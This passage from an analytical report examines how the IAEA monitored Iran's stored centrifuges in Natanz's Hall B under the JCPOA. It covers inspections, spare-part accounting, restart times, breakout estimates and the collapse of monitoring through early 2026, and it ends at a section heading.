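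Someone therefore had to be there to read the data. Iran agreed to give inspectors long-term visas and working space, and to accept between 130 and 150 designated inspectors within nine months. It would generally accept only people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. By September 2016 the IAEA had reported that Iran had provided the visas and working space and accepted additional inspectors. The arrangement worked, but it made continuity of knowledge depend on physical access. If the seals had sent their data directly to Vienna, the IAEA could have kept receiving at least some information with no inspector in the country, as long as Iran left the equipment and the connection alone.

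The IAEA confirmed in February 2016 that all the stored centrifuges and infrastructure had remained in storage under continuous monitoring, and that inspectors had obtained daily access when they asked for it. Its May, September and November reports contained much the same finding, each time in a single sentence. The IAEA did not include seal records, images or a count of the machines in Hall B, so readers had to trust the inspectors' conclusion. *Inspections and Monitoring* judged that the deal gave inspectors enough tools to verify Iran's limits at declared sites with high confidence, though it based this on the deal's provisions, not the results.

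The ten-year cap on operating centrifuges at Natanz was due to end five years before the monitoring of the stored ones. After the tenth year, Iran could begin installing infrastructure for the IR-8, a much newer model, in Hall B itself, so the negotiators apparently never meant the hall to be a permanent store. Had the deal run its full course, inspectors would have spent the last five years monitoring old machines there while Iran turned the hall back into an enrichment plant.

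### New centrifuges

Sealing 13,500 centrifuges achieves little if the owner can secretly build more, so the deal also controlled rotor tubes and the bellows that join them. Under paragraphs 79 and 80, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all these parts, including those inside existing centrifuges, and report every later change. Inspectors could check the inventory and keep the parts under containment and surveillance. These controls were to last 20 years, longer than the monitoring of Hall B.

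Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts and let inspectors monitor it continuously. This equipment included flow-forming machines, which stretch a thick metal tube into a long thin one; filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre into tubes; and mandrels, the cylindrical forms that give the tubes their shape. Inspectors had to verify that Iran used this equipment to make centrifuges only for purposes the deal allowed.

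The 2016 reports show these controls at work. On 22 February, Iran declared that it had stopped making rotor tubes, and inspectors verified this on 7 March. On 2 May, Iran wrote that it intended to start again. The IAEA established that it had not done so by 22 May, and later established that production had resumed on 26 June. Inspectors could thus date a change in a factory to within a couple of weeks at worst, and apparently to the day in June. The dates did not show whether Iran needed the new tubes, which mattered because the deal let it make components only for its permitted programme. In September, the IAEA and Iran were still holding technical discussions related to the manufacturing.

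As with the centrifuges themselves, monitoring was weakest for anything Iran had not declared. *Inspections and Monitoring* says that Iran's missile programme used its own flow-forming and filament-winding machines, which Iran did not have to declare or open to inspection as long as they had no nuclear use. Iran could in principle have moved some of them to centrifuge production. According to the guide, intelligence agencies were more likely than inspectors to discover such activity.

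### Spare parts

Replacing IR-1s that the IAEA had confirmed as failed was the only regular movement out of Hall B that the annex allowed. Because Iran could take out just one stored machine for each failed one, inspectors had a simple way to check their records. Every replacement adds one failed machine and takes one from the store, while the number installed stays the same. As long as Iran makes no new IR-1s, it follows that

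installed + stored + failed = constant.

A sum that was too low would have meant a centrifuge was missing, and a sum that was too high would have meant Iran had built or imported one without declaring it.

Paragraph 62 kept the total from growing. Iran could not make new IR-1s while it had more than 500 in stock. If the stock fell to 500 or below during the first ten years, Iran could resume production, but no faster than its centrifuges failed on average, and without taking the stock above 500.

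The IAEA reported how many replacement IR-1s Iran took out of storage in each period between its reports. Iran took none in the period covered by the May 2016 report, 96 in the period up to the September report, and another 48 by 9 November, for a total of 144. The withdrawals came in multiples of 48, which suggests that Iran replaced machines in batches, so the figures are only a rough guide to when individual centrifuges failed.

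The 144 withdrawals give a rough idea of how many spares Iran needed. If they covered all the failures since the end of February, about 4 per cent of the 5,060 operating machines were failing each year. If they covered only those since late May, the rate was about 6 per cent. At those rates, Iran would have used 2,000 to 3,200 spares over ten years. The removed equipment included about 12,200 IR-1s, so the stock would have stayed far above 500, and paragraph 62 would not have allowed Iran to resume production.

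This strengthens the critics' case for destroying some of the machines. At the higher estimated failure rate, Iran could have scrapped more than 8,000 excess IR-1s and still had enough spares for ten years, plus 500 in reserve. A few months of data aren't conclusive, and centrifuges may fail more often as they age. But Iran would have needed nearly everything it had stored only if the failure rate had risen to almost four times the higher estimate and stayed there for the whole decade.

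Inspectors also recorded a small movement that was not for spare parts. By May 2016 Iran had taken two IR-1 rotors out of storage and moved them to a declared centrifuge workshop, to test whether they could be used to produce stable isotopes. The IAEA noted that the tests had not begun by 8 May and later verified that they started on 7 June. Read strictly, paragraph 70 allowed stored centrifuges out only as replacements, but another clause permitted research on stable isotopes at declared workshops, and the IAEA did not describe the move as a breach. The episode is good evidence that inspectors followed individual parts closely, since they could account for two rotors from a store of more than 13,000 machines and date the start of the tests.

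### What the monitoring cost

The IAEA estimated that its work in Iran under the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol would cost €9.2 million a year. This covered far more than Hall B. Inspectors also had to monitor uranium ore production, heavy water, centrifuge workshops and the enrichment that Iran was still allowed to do, and they had new access rights across the country. The IAEA did not publish a separate figure for the stored centrifuges.

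Dividing the full €9.2 million by the number of stored machines gives a ceiling of about €680 per centrifuge a year, and the true figure must have been much lower. Because the €9.2 million was additional money, the calculation leaves out Iran's own expenses and the routine inspections at Natanz that the IAEA was already paying for.

The IAEA Bulletin reported in June 2016 that the number of IAEA staff working on Iran had risen by almost a quarter in a year and had more than doubled since before 2014, when monitoring of an earlier interim deal began. The daily volume of images and other data had nearly doubled over the same period.

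In 2016 all of the €9.2 million had to come from extrabudgetary funds, which governments give on top of their regular contributions. The IAEA had €8.8 million available by late February and €11.0 million by November, including money left over from monitoring the interim deal. It had spent €15.2 million on that earlier work and on preparing for the JCPOA, and 31 member states had contributed all but €1 million of this. The IAEA's authority to monitor the deal was "subject to the availability of funds", so its inspectors could watch the centrifuges for 15 years only if governments kept paying.

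## How fast stored centrifuges returned to use

Critics and defenders of the deal agreed that Iran still had its centrifuges. They disagreed about the restart time, which has five parts:

restart time = decision and planning + unsealing + reinstallation + testing + build-up to normal output.

The parts can overlap, for instance when one crew fits pipes while another brings in centrifuges. Adding up the estimates for each part therefore gives a total close to the longest likely time.

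The published dates tend to run from a letter announcing the work to the first enrichment that inspectors verified. This may leave out weeks at either end, because governments decide in private and the IAEA usually reports when a cascade begins to enrich uranium, which may be well before it runs normally. The period between the dates can also be longer than the work required, because inspectors may check some days after the gas starts to flow and Iran was not always in a hurry.

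### Two cascades at Natanz, 2019

The United States announced in May 2018 that it would withdraw from the deal, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. On 5 September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani said that Iran would drop every limit on centrifuge research.

Three days later Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would reinstall the pipework in two lines of the Natanz pilot plant, one for 164 IR-4 centrifuges and one for 164 IR-2ms. It had moved 326 machines of these two types from the pilot plant into Hall B before Implementation Day, so it planned to put back almost exactly the number it had removed.

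IAEA inspectors saw preparations for the pipework on the day of the letter. On 25 September, 17 days later, the IAEA found that crews were still fitting the pipes but had already started to reinstall centrifuges in both lines. By 30 October, 52 days after the letter, inspectors had verified that both cascades were accumulating enriched uranium, according to the agency's quarterly report of 11 November, as summarised in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (Albright and Stricker, 2019). Either cascade could have started earlier, since 30 October is the date of the check.

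"Accumulating" here means keeping the enriched uranium separate from the depleted uranium. The deal let Iran test some advanced machines with uranium, but Iran had to mix the two streams back together afterwards, so the tests yielded only data. In September 2019 Iran altered the pipe connections to keep the streams apart. It had done this by 8 September in two neighbouring lines that already had pipework and small cascades. By 25 September every cascade installed in those lines was accumulating enriched uranium or ready to. The two large cascades took longer because crews had to rebuild them first.

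The centrifuges also kept running. On 25 February 2020 Iran was feeding uranium into all 164 machines in both the IR-2m and IR-4 cascades, according to the IAEA report circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). In September 2020 the IAEA reported that the IR-2m cascade still had 164 machines and the IR-4 cascade had 156. Nearly four years in storage had evidently not ruined them. Neither report gives the output of either cascade, so it is unclear when, or whether, they reached normal production.

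Some of the 328 machines may not have come from Hall B. The UN Security Council document confirms that Iran withdrew stored centrifuges and infrastructure for the pilot plant, but does not give the number of centrifuges. It also states that Iran had made new rotor tubes and bellows for cascades at the plant, including these two. Albright and Stricker treated both cascades as redeployed stock. Iran had little time to build 328 new machines, which supports their view.

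Conditions favoured a quick restart. The cascades were few, and Iran had installed the same models in the same plant before. Iran also didn't need to hide the work from inspectors, because the stored machines stayed under IAEA monitoring while crews moved them. That monitoring gave other governments plenty of warning, since inspectors knew about the work on its first day, up to 52 days before they confirmed the result.

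The two cascades made up only 2.4 per cent of the machines Iran had put into storage, yet they added a quarter to the enrichment capacity that the deal allowed. Analysts measure this capacity in separative work units (SWU) a year, which express how much isotope sorting a machine does. Albright and Stricker credited an IR-1 in a working cascade with 0.9 SWU a year, an IR-2m with 3.7 and an IR-4 with 3.3. At those rates the two cascades added about 1,147 SWU a year, equivalent to 1,275 IR-1s.

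### Fordow's idle cascades

Fordow allows a comparison between centrifuges idled in different ways. Two of its six cascades had been spinning without uranium, two stood idle, and Iran had set aside the last two for stable isotopes.

On 5 November 2019 Iran asked the IAEA to have inspectors at Fordow the following day. The inspectors watched a cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride arrive from Natanz, and Iran connected it to the two spinning cascades. According to the IAEA, Iran first passivated the cascades, treating them with the gas to prepare them for enrichment. Enrichment began on 9 November. The two idle cascades were enriching by 25 November and the two isotope cascades by 22 January 2020, which brought all 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow into use.

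| Cascades | State beforehand | Longest possible time from notice to enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow, first pair | Spinning without uranium | 4 days |
| Fordow, second pair | Idle, infrastructure in place | 20 days |
| Natanz pilot plant, IR-4 and IR-2m | Machines and pipework removed | 52 days |
| Fordow, third pair | Disconnected from the uranium feed | 78 days |

In the first three rows, the more an owner has dismantled, the longer a restart takes. The last pair of cascades at Fordow is an exception, because it took 78 days even though most of its equipment had never left the building. Iran brought the Fordow cascades back one pair at a time, so the 78 days may include weeks when nobody was working on the last pair. All the Fordow figures also start from the letter of 5 November, and Iran could have begun preparing earlier.

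The difference between four days and 52 supports the negotiators' decision to remove most of the excess machines instead of just switching them off. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iranian Centrifuge Advances*, written after the interim deal of 2013, called turning on the centrifuges that Iran had installed but never used perhaps the quickest way for it to speed up its programme. Iran then needed two months to break out with the centrifuges it was running, and one month if it turned on the unused ones as well. Once those were moved into Hall B, Iran would have to reinstall them before it could use them.

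### Removing the seals in 2006

Iran had restarted sealed equipment once before. It voluntarily suspended its enrichment work in the early 2000s, and the IAEA sealed much of the equipment. On 3 January 2006 Iran gave notice that it would resume research from 9 January. It removed the seals on 10 and 11 January while inspectors watched.

*Iran's Next Steps* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports 52 seals at three sites. According to the IAEA (2006), they covered centrifuge components, special steel and aluminium, manufacturing and quality-control equipment, two cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and some process equipment at the Natanz pilot plant. The seals therefore applied more to the materials and equipment for making centrifuges than to finished machines.

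Removing the seals took two days, but the repairs took much longer. By 30 January inspectors had seen a substantial renovation of the pilot plant's gas-handling system, but no new centrifuges being installed and no uranium being fed in, according to an IAEA brief attached to Annan (2006), *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*.

On 11 February, 32 days after it began removing the seals, Iran started enrichment by feeding gas into a single centrifuge. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that Iran fed gas into a cascade of ten machines four days later and was testing a cascade of 20 under vacuum by 22 February. In March it completed a cascade of 164 and began testing it with uranium. On 13 April Iran declared that it had reached 3.6 per cent enrichment. The IAEA reported at the end of that month that samples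 taken five days after the declaration tended to confirm this.

The month it took to get a single machine working is a poor guide to when a plant will produce anything useful. The full cascade took between 50 and 80 days from the removal of the seals to its first tests with uranium, and about three months to reach the declared enrichment level. Albright and Hinderstein had forecast in January that Iran would need two months or more to get the cascade ready, which was about right.

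They also reported that about 30 per cent of the cascade's centrifuges had crashed or broken when Iran shut it down at the start of the suspension. Iran had disconnected some of the pipes and exposed them to humidity, which could have corroded them. In those months, crews therefore had to make repairs, then reconnect the cascade and run it under vacuum for several weeks. A careless shutdown can thus damage a cascade and lengthen a later restart, even if nobody intends to disable it.

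Albright and Hinderstein expected Iran to need six months to a year to demonstrate that the cascade worked properly. The Institute for Science and International Security (2006) reported that by August 2006 Iran was still not running the cascade consistently and seemed to be getting less enriched uranium from it than it should. Diplomats in Vienna attributed this to either technical problems or a deliberate slowdown during negotiations. If technical problems were to blame, restarting took well over seven months, although enrichment had begun after one month.

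Iran had never run a full cascade with uranium before 2006. By 2019 it had more than a decade of experience, and it rebuilt two full cascades in less time than it had once needed to bring one to its declared enrichment level. Experience shortens restarts, and an owner continues to gain it by operating some machines while the rest are in storage, as the deal allowed Iran to do.

### From 328 machines to 13,000

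The estimated time to reinstall 13,000 centrifuges depends heavily on the rate used. In 2019 Iran reinstalled 328 machines in at most 64 days, counting to the publication of the IAEA report on 11 November. That is about five a day, and at that pace 13,000 would take about seven years. Counting to 30 October, when inspectors confirmed that both cascades were working, gives about six a day and five and a half years. Iran removed IR-1s from the main Natanz plant at 147 a day in 2015, and if it could reinstall them at that rate, 13,000 would take about three months.

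Iran later installed centrifuges at a rate between these. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Faragasso and Stricker, 2024) reports that Iran installed ten cascades of IR-2ms and nine of IR-6s, a more powerful model, between 11 May and 16 August 2024. Each cascade has 174 machines, so Iran installed about 3,300 in 97 days.

| Basis for the estimate | Machines a day | Time for 13,000 |
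|---|---|---|
| Reinstallation at the pilot plant, 2019 | 6 | 5.6 years |
| Installation at Natanz and Fordow, 2012–13 | 15 | 2.4 years |
| Installation at all three plants, summer 2024 | 34 | 1 year |
| Removal from the main Natanz plant, 2015 | 147 | 3 months |
| Salehi's threat to reinstall everything | 289 | 45 days |

Neither the lowest rate nor the removal rate is a forecast. The first comes from one small project, and several crews could have worked on different cascades at once. If one team needs 52 days for 328 machines, then c teams working side by side need

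time for 13,000 machines = (13,000 ÷ 328) × 52 ÷ c days.

Ten teams would finish in about seven months and 20 in about three and a half. The formula is too optimistic for large numbers of teams, which would compete for the same experienced technicians and leak-testing equipment. But it shows how much the seven-year figure depends on assuming that Iran would never assign more people to the job.

Shared infrastructure also complicates the calculation, because the first new cascade has to wait for work that later ones do not need to repeat. On 20 July 2020, Iran announced that it would move three cascades from the pilot plant to the main Natanz plant, though it later decided to install equivalent ones instead. By 2 September, 44 days after the announcement, it had fitted the main and branch pipes for one unit. On 14 November it began feeding uranium into the first cascade, of 174 IR-2ms (IAEA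 2020). That was 117 days after the announcement, more than twice as long as the pilot plant had needed for two cascades. Once a unit has its pipes, the next cascade should go faster, though Iran did not take full advantage of this. By 7 March 2021 it was feeding a third IR-2m cascade, had installed a fourth and was working on a fifth, according to an IAEA update carried by Crisis Group.

How fast the machines could return to use also depended on their condition. About 4,100 of the IR-1s that Iran removed from the main plant had been enriching uranium, some perhaps for years. If IR-1s broke as often during the 2015 shutdown as they had at the start of the earlier suspension, more than a thousand of these would have needed repair before use. The other 6,300 or so had been idle and were probably in better shape. Any estimate that treats all the stored IR-1s as ready to run is therefore too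 high by an unknown amount.

The removal rate leaves out the testing that makes installation slow. The 2024 rate comes closest to what Iran could do with several plants and experienced crews, but it counts only installation. When the period ended, 16 of the 31 IR-2m cascades at the main plant and eight of the ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow were not yet enriching.

What Iran did gives some support to an estimate of about a year for a large restart. Meeting Salehi's 45 days would have required more than eight times the fastest installation rate in the table. Iran was not rushing to build a bomb in any of these periods, so it might have gone faster in an emergency.

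### What the stored IR-2ms did to breakout time

The IR-2ms were the obvious ones to bring back first. Using Albright and Stricker's outputs, the 1,008 from the main plant could have added 82 per cent to the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s that stayed. If the IR-1s alone need B months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and all the IR-2ms start together after d months, the breakout time T (when it is longer than d) satisfies

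T + 0.82 × (T − d) = B.

If B is 12 months and d, the reinstallation time, is two months, T is about seven and a half months. If reinstallation takes six months, roughly as long as Iran needed to install its six IR-2m cascades in 2013, T is a little over nine months. The stored IR-2ms could therefore have shortened a one-year estimate by three to four and a half months. The result for two-month reinstallation is close to the low estimate of seven months that Albright and colleagues gave after Implementation Day.

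In 2015 Kuperman, the critic of the official estimate, arrived at only three months. In his exchange with the Belfer Center, he first halved the official 12 months to six because he thought a bomb would need 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27. He cut this to four because Iran could convert part of its stock of nearly 20 per cent enriched uranium back into gas and start from that. He then subtracted a month for the IR-2ms, which he assumed Iran could reinstall within two months.

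With B = 4 and d = 2, the formula gives just over three months, almost exactly his answer. His estimate for the IR-2ms was therefore reasonable if Iran could reinstall them that fast, but those machines accounted for only one of the nine months between his figure and the official one. The other eight came from his assumptions about the size of a bomb and the uranium stock, which have nothing to do with storage. Critics could have made a better case that Hall B was dangerous by leaving those assumptions out.

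A response from the Belfer Center gave his original newspaper article a mock prize for confusing the public debate. Brookings published a more technical reply arguing that reinstallation is slow, and later evidence partly supports it. Six cascades in two months would have been about three times the pace of the pilot plant in 2019. At the main plant, Iran had only three IR-2m cascades running more than seven months after it announced the first. But Iran was not rushing in either case, and in 2024 it installed ten IR-2m cascades in just over three months. Installing six in two months therefore looks ambitious for 2015, but not absurd.

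Other estimates assume Iran would bring back more than the IR-2ms. The Belfer Center's policy brief estimated that Iran's pre-deal set of 9,000 working IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in four to five months. With all 15,000 installed IR-1s running, the time would fall to three months or less. The Tower quoted Albright as saying that restoring the original capacity would bring breakout time to "far less than a year". These estimates start once the machines are reinstalled, so they leave out the time needed for reinstallation, which adds to the total unless Iran keeps enriching in the meantime.

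Part of the dispute over breakout time concerned the IR-1's output rather than reinstallation. The Washington Institute suggested that breakout would take seven or eight months even with only the permitted IR-1s, because figures from Salehi implied that each produced about 1.3 SWU a year. Albright and Stricker's later figure of 0.9 is about 30 per cent lower, and reducing 12 months by the same proportion gives just over eight. Disagreement about the IR-1's output could therefore shift the estimate about as much as bringing a thousand IR-2ms out of storage.

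The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* defended the 12-month figure but questioned how much it mattered. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones. On this view, the deal's realistic aim was to make an open breakout unattractive. The restart time of stored machines is then less important but still relevant, because an open breakout is unattractive only if it is slow enough for others to intervene.

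Albright and Stricker lowered their estimate from 8–12 months to 6–10 in November 2019, after the first stored cascades had returned to use. They had also switched to a new model, and Iran's uranium stock had grown past the 300-kilogram limit. The redeployed machines therefore explain only part of the change, and the 2019 evidence does not settle the argument.

When governments discussed reviving the deal, JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) objected that Iran would store about 1,850 advanced machines that it could quickly redeploy. If each was as good as an IR-2m, together they would have had one and a half times the capacity of the permitted IR-1s. With a two-month delay in returning them to use, the formula above would give a breakout time of about six months, compared with seven and a half for the machines stored in 2016.

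### How many stored machines Iran used again

Far fewer than 13,000 machines are known to have returned to use. Most of the recorded withdrawals were IR-1s that replaced failed ones. Iran took out 144 in 2016, 118 in the periods covered by three successive IAEA reports in 2019, 92 by early March 2020 and 104 between the June and September reports that year, for a total of 458. The true number by September 2020 was probably higher, because this total leaves out most of 2017 and 2018 and one quarter of 2020.

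Withdrawals from storage were becoming more frequent. Albright and Stricker put the rate in mid-2019 at about 20 a month, or nearly 5 per cent of the operating IR-1s a year. The 104 withdrawn in the summer of 2020 correspond to about 8 per cent a year. Even at that rate, Iran would have used only a third of its stored IR-1s in ten years.

The 328 advanced machines at the pilot plant bring the recorded total to nearly 800. Some stored equipment also went to Fordow, but the IAEA did not specify how much. After February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency data on withdrawals, so later figures are estimates. By August 2024 the main Natanz plant had 36 cascades of IR-1s, six more than the deal allowed. Albright and colleagues wrote that these IR-1s were generally believed to come from the old stock. Six cascades hold about 1,000 machines, which would raise the total to roughly 1,800.

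A generous estimate of how many stored centrifuges returned to use might reach 5,000. This assumes that Iran kept replacing about 100 IR-1s a quarter until August 2024, that another 500 are missing from the earlier record because of its gaps, and that every stored IR-2m and IR-4 went back into a cascade. These assumptions are uncertain, and a large accident could have pushed the number higher. But if they hold, more than half of the machines that Iran put into storage were still unused eight years later, even though no limit then prevented Iran from using them.

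### New machines overtook the stored ones

Iran had better machines to install by then. In August 2024, it had about 16,900 centrifuges in place, of which nearly 10,600 were advanced models, according to Albright and colleagues. It had put only 1,334 advanced machines into storage before Implementation Day. Even if all of those had been reinstalled, about seven in eight of the advanced machines in place must have come from elsewhere.

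At first Iran deployed the stored centrifuges much faster than new ones. In September 2019 it told the IAEA that it would also build a cascade of 164 IR-6s at the pilot plant. By early November it had installed 30 of them, and the two cascades of older advanced models were already working. It was running 72 IR-6s in February 2020 and 120 at the end of August, eleven months after the announcement. Iran may have had other reasons for going slowly with a new model, but it probably could not install IR-6s faster than it could make them.

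In September 2019, inspectors found that Iran was making centrifuge rotor tubes from carbon fibre outside the agreed surveillance. A year later, the IAEA reported that Iran was making rotors for cascades the deal did not allow. Iran made no new IR-1s because it had thousands in storage. It was also preparing new centrifuges for the pilot-plant line whose old pipes it had filled with epoxy.

Each new centrifuge model made the old stock less important because it had a higher output. Albright and Stricker estimated that an IR-6 in a cascade would have nearly seven times the output of an IR-1. By August 2024 Iran had ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow, or 1,740 machines. On that estimate, their capacity was about equal to that of all 12,190 IR-1s Iran had put into storage. Iran had installed eight of the ten cascades in 97 days.

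Albright and colleagues put Iran's installed capacity in August 2024 at 48,800 SWU a year. All the machines stored in 2015 and 2016 would have supplied about 15,800 SWU a year, at the outputs assumed above and with none broken. Destroying them would have slowed Iran's first steps in 2019 and deprived it of spares, but it could not have prevented most of the later growth.

Some of the later machines may not have been new. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether the ten IR-2m cascades that Iran installed in the summer of 2024 came from recent production or a secret store. They suspected that Iran had built many IR-2ms before 2016 and falsely declared that it had not. The main plant had 5,394 IR-2ms by the summer of 2024, but the declared stock in storage could have supplied fewer than 1,200. If they are right, Iran kept thousands of centrifuges outside Hall B, where inspectors checked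 the seals on the stored machines.

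## How the monitoring of the stored centrifuges ended

The deal provided for 15 years of monitoring in Hall B, but inspectors got just over five. Iran stopped the monitoring in February 2021 and made the IAEA take down its cameras in June 2022. Inspectors lost all access to Natanz in June 2025 because of war. There is no public sign that anyone secretly opened the store or defeated a seal there while inspectors still had access.

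The IAEA had the money and inspectors to continue monitoring, but not Iran's permission. In May 2025 it reported that governments had pledged enough to pay for its JCPOA work until the end of the year. It also had 124 designated inspectors for Iran, close to the number the deal provided for.

| Period | What inspectors could know about stored centrifuges | What they could know about installed centrifuges |
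|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Everything, from a continuous record and daily access on request | Numbers and use, with daily access on request |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Nothing at the time, though cameras kept recording | Numbers and use, from regular visits |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Nothing reliable, as there were no recordings | Numbers and use, from regular visits |
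| Since June 2025 | Only what satellite images show | Only what satellite images show |

### Iran withdraws its permission

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, and American sanctions returned later that year. Iran kept to its limits for another year, then announced on 8 May 2019 that it would stop some of its measures. It presented this as a lawful response to the American withdrawal, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Paragraph 26 records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would give it grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Paragraph 36 allows a party to do the same if the dispute procedure fails to satisfy it.

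The order of events fits that explanation, but the withdrawal alone does not explain the timing. Iran let the IAEA keep monitoring Hall B for almost three years after the withdrawal, even while crews removed advanced centrifuges from it in 2019. When Iran dropped all operational limits on its programme in January 2020, it still promised to cooperate with inspectors "as in the past".

The monitoring ended because of a new law that Iran's parliament called the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests". It required the government to end inspections that went beyond the ordinary safeguards agreement. On 15 February 2021 Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice that it would stop what it called voluntary transparency measures, including the continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges under paragraph 70. As the law's title suggests, Iran was using inspectors'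 access to bargain for sanctions relief.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had warned Iran four days earlier that the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later. On 23 February, the day the halt took effect, the IAEA confirmed for the last time that all stored centrifuges and infrastructure had remained under continuous monitoring. It also recorded that Iran had withdrawn 97 IR-1s since November to replace failed ones, so the record of Hall B was good until the halt.

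Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants regularly, because the ordinary safeguards agreement covers places that handle uranium. They could count the centrifuges in the cascades but could no longer track the ones in storage. If Iran moved machines from Hall B to a declared plant, inspectors would now find out when they saw the machines being installed, rather than when the machines left storage. Visits every few weeks would probably still have revealed a project as slow as the 2019 one before it was finished. But if Iran moved machines to a secret site, inspectors would have no chance to see them.

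### Cameras that recorded for nobody

Two days before the halt, Grossi and Salehi agreed that the IAEA's equipment would keep running for up to three months, but that the agency would not see the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise erase them. The two sides extended the arrangement several times, and it lasted until 8 June 2022, more than 15 months. From September 2021, Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace their memory cards, but the used cards had to stay in the country.

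An arrangement like this gives no warning. If Iran had emptied Hall B in summer 2021, the cameras would have recorded it, but the IAEA would not have known at the time. Inspectors may still be able to reconstruct the record later. If governments had revived the deal in spring 2022, inspectors could have reviewed the whole period and counted every machine that left the hall, provided the cameras had worked throughout and Iran handed over all the recordings.

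In June 2022, after talks on reviving the deal had stalled, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors passed a resolution criticising Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same week, Iran told the IAEA to remove its equipment. According to the IAEA, this was 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant and another that measured flow at a heavy-water plant. The IAEA left the equipment in storage at the facilities under its own seals. Since 10 June 2022 there have been no recordings that could show whether Iran took IR-1s out of storage.

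Grossi said at the time that the IAEA would be unable to maintain continuity of knowledge after another three or four weeks. Nobody restored the cameras in time. In September 2023 the agency explained that, even if Iran returned to the deal in full, inspectors would have to start again from a new baseline, meaning a fresh inventory. They would be trying to solve

machines elsewhere = machines known in 2021 + machines made since − machines scrapped − machines counted now.

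Inspectors can count the centrifuges in Hall B themselves, but they would depend on Iran's records for how many it has made and scrapped since 2021. Even a perfect count therefore could not rule out a hidden stock. The problem is smaller for IR-1s than for advanced models, because Iran was not making replacement IR-1s when monitoring stopped.

In 2023, after a joint statement in March, the IAEA resumed some surveillance by installing cameras in workshops at Isfahan where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows, but it again had no access to the data. It did not report resuming surveillance in Hall B.

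### Sealed machines from Karaj

In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. The attack also damaged some of the IAEA's cameras there. Iran kept inspectors from replacing the cameras for about six months, and it could not produce the memory unit of one that had been destroyed.

Iran later stopped production at Karaj and moved the machines to Natanz. On 4 April 2022 inspectors found them there, still under IAEA seal, and the agency concluded that they were not in use. The inspectors could tell this without having followed the move because the seals had moved with the machines. A seal on only the workshop door could not have shown whether the machines were used after they left.

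Iran moved the machines despite the seals, which delayed production only briefly. Inspectors installed cameras at the new workshop and removed the seals on 12 April. The next day, Iran told the IAEA that the machines would start operating that day. In June the IAEA had to take those cameras down as well.

The IAEA's list of the equipment it removed in 2022 does not mention seals, so some may still be attached to the store in Hall B. If inspectors ever return and find both the seals and the enclosure around them intact, they might recover part of the lost history. It is doubtful, though, that the enclosure survived two rounds of air strikes.

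### Hall B before the war

In late 2022 Iran announced plans to install eight enrichment units in the building that contains Hall B. The old centrifuges occupied part of this space. The IAEA noted that each unit could hold up to 18 cascades if the building followed the design of its neighbour. That would allow up to 144 cascades, or about 25,000 centrifuges at the usual 174 per cascade, which is more than Iran had in all its declared plants in 2025.

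The IAEA verified in August 2023 and again on 28 May 2025 that installation there had not begun. Inspectors could evidently still check the building for construction work, and they might have noticed if thousands of machines were missing. But the agency published no count of the stored centrifuges either time, and its May 2025 report listed verifying stored machines among the activities Iran no longer allowed.

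### Air strikes and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

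The IAEA judged from satellite images that the main Natanz plant was extensively damaged, with signs of direct hits on the underground enrichment halls. It did not say whether Hall B was one of the halls hit. A power cut alone would not have damaged the stored machines, though it can wreck spinning centrifuges. The strikes also destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. If the Isfahan workshop was one of those with the 2023 cameras, the recordings may be lost too.

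Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. This figure probably leaves out the contents of Hall B, since installed machines alone could account for it. Before the attacks, the IAEA had counted more than 20,000 machines in full-sized cascades, and smaller test lines held others. If Iran had used no more than 5,000 of the machines it stored in 2016, at least 8,500 were still idle somewhere.

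Next, in August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal had a "snapback" clause that let any party bring back the old sanctions by complaining that Iran was not keeping its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. The three countries had offered to delay the process if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records a complaint in the Council that Iran had not done so.

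The old resolutions applied again from 28 September 2025. On paper they are stricter than the deal, because they require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran regards their return as void, and no inspector could check whether it was complying. Earlier that month Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors visited several undamaged sites, but none of the enrichment plants.

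On 20 November the Board asked the IAEA to report on Iran's inventories of "centrifuges and related equipment". Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, stated that the agency could not verify those inventories. Satellite images had shown activity at Natanz, but inspectors could not determine its purpose without going there.

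### The second war and the position in November 2026

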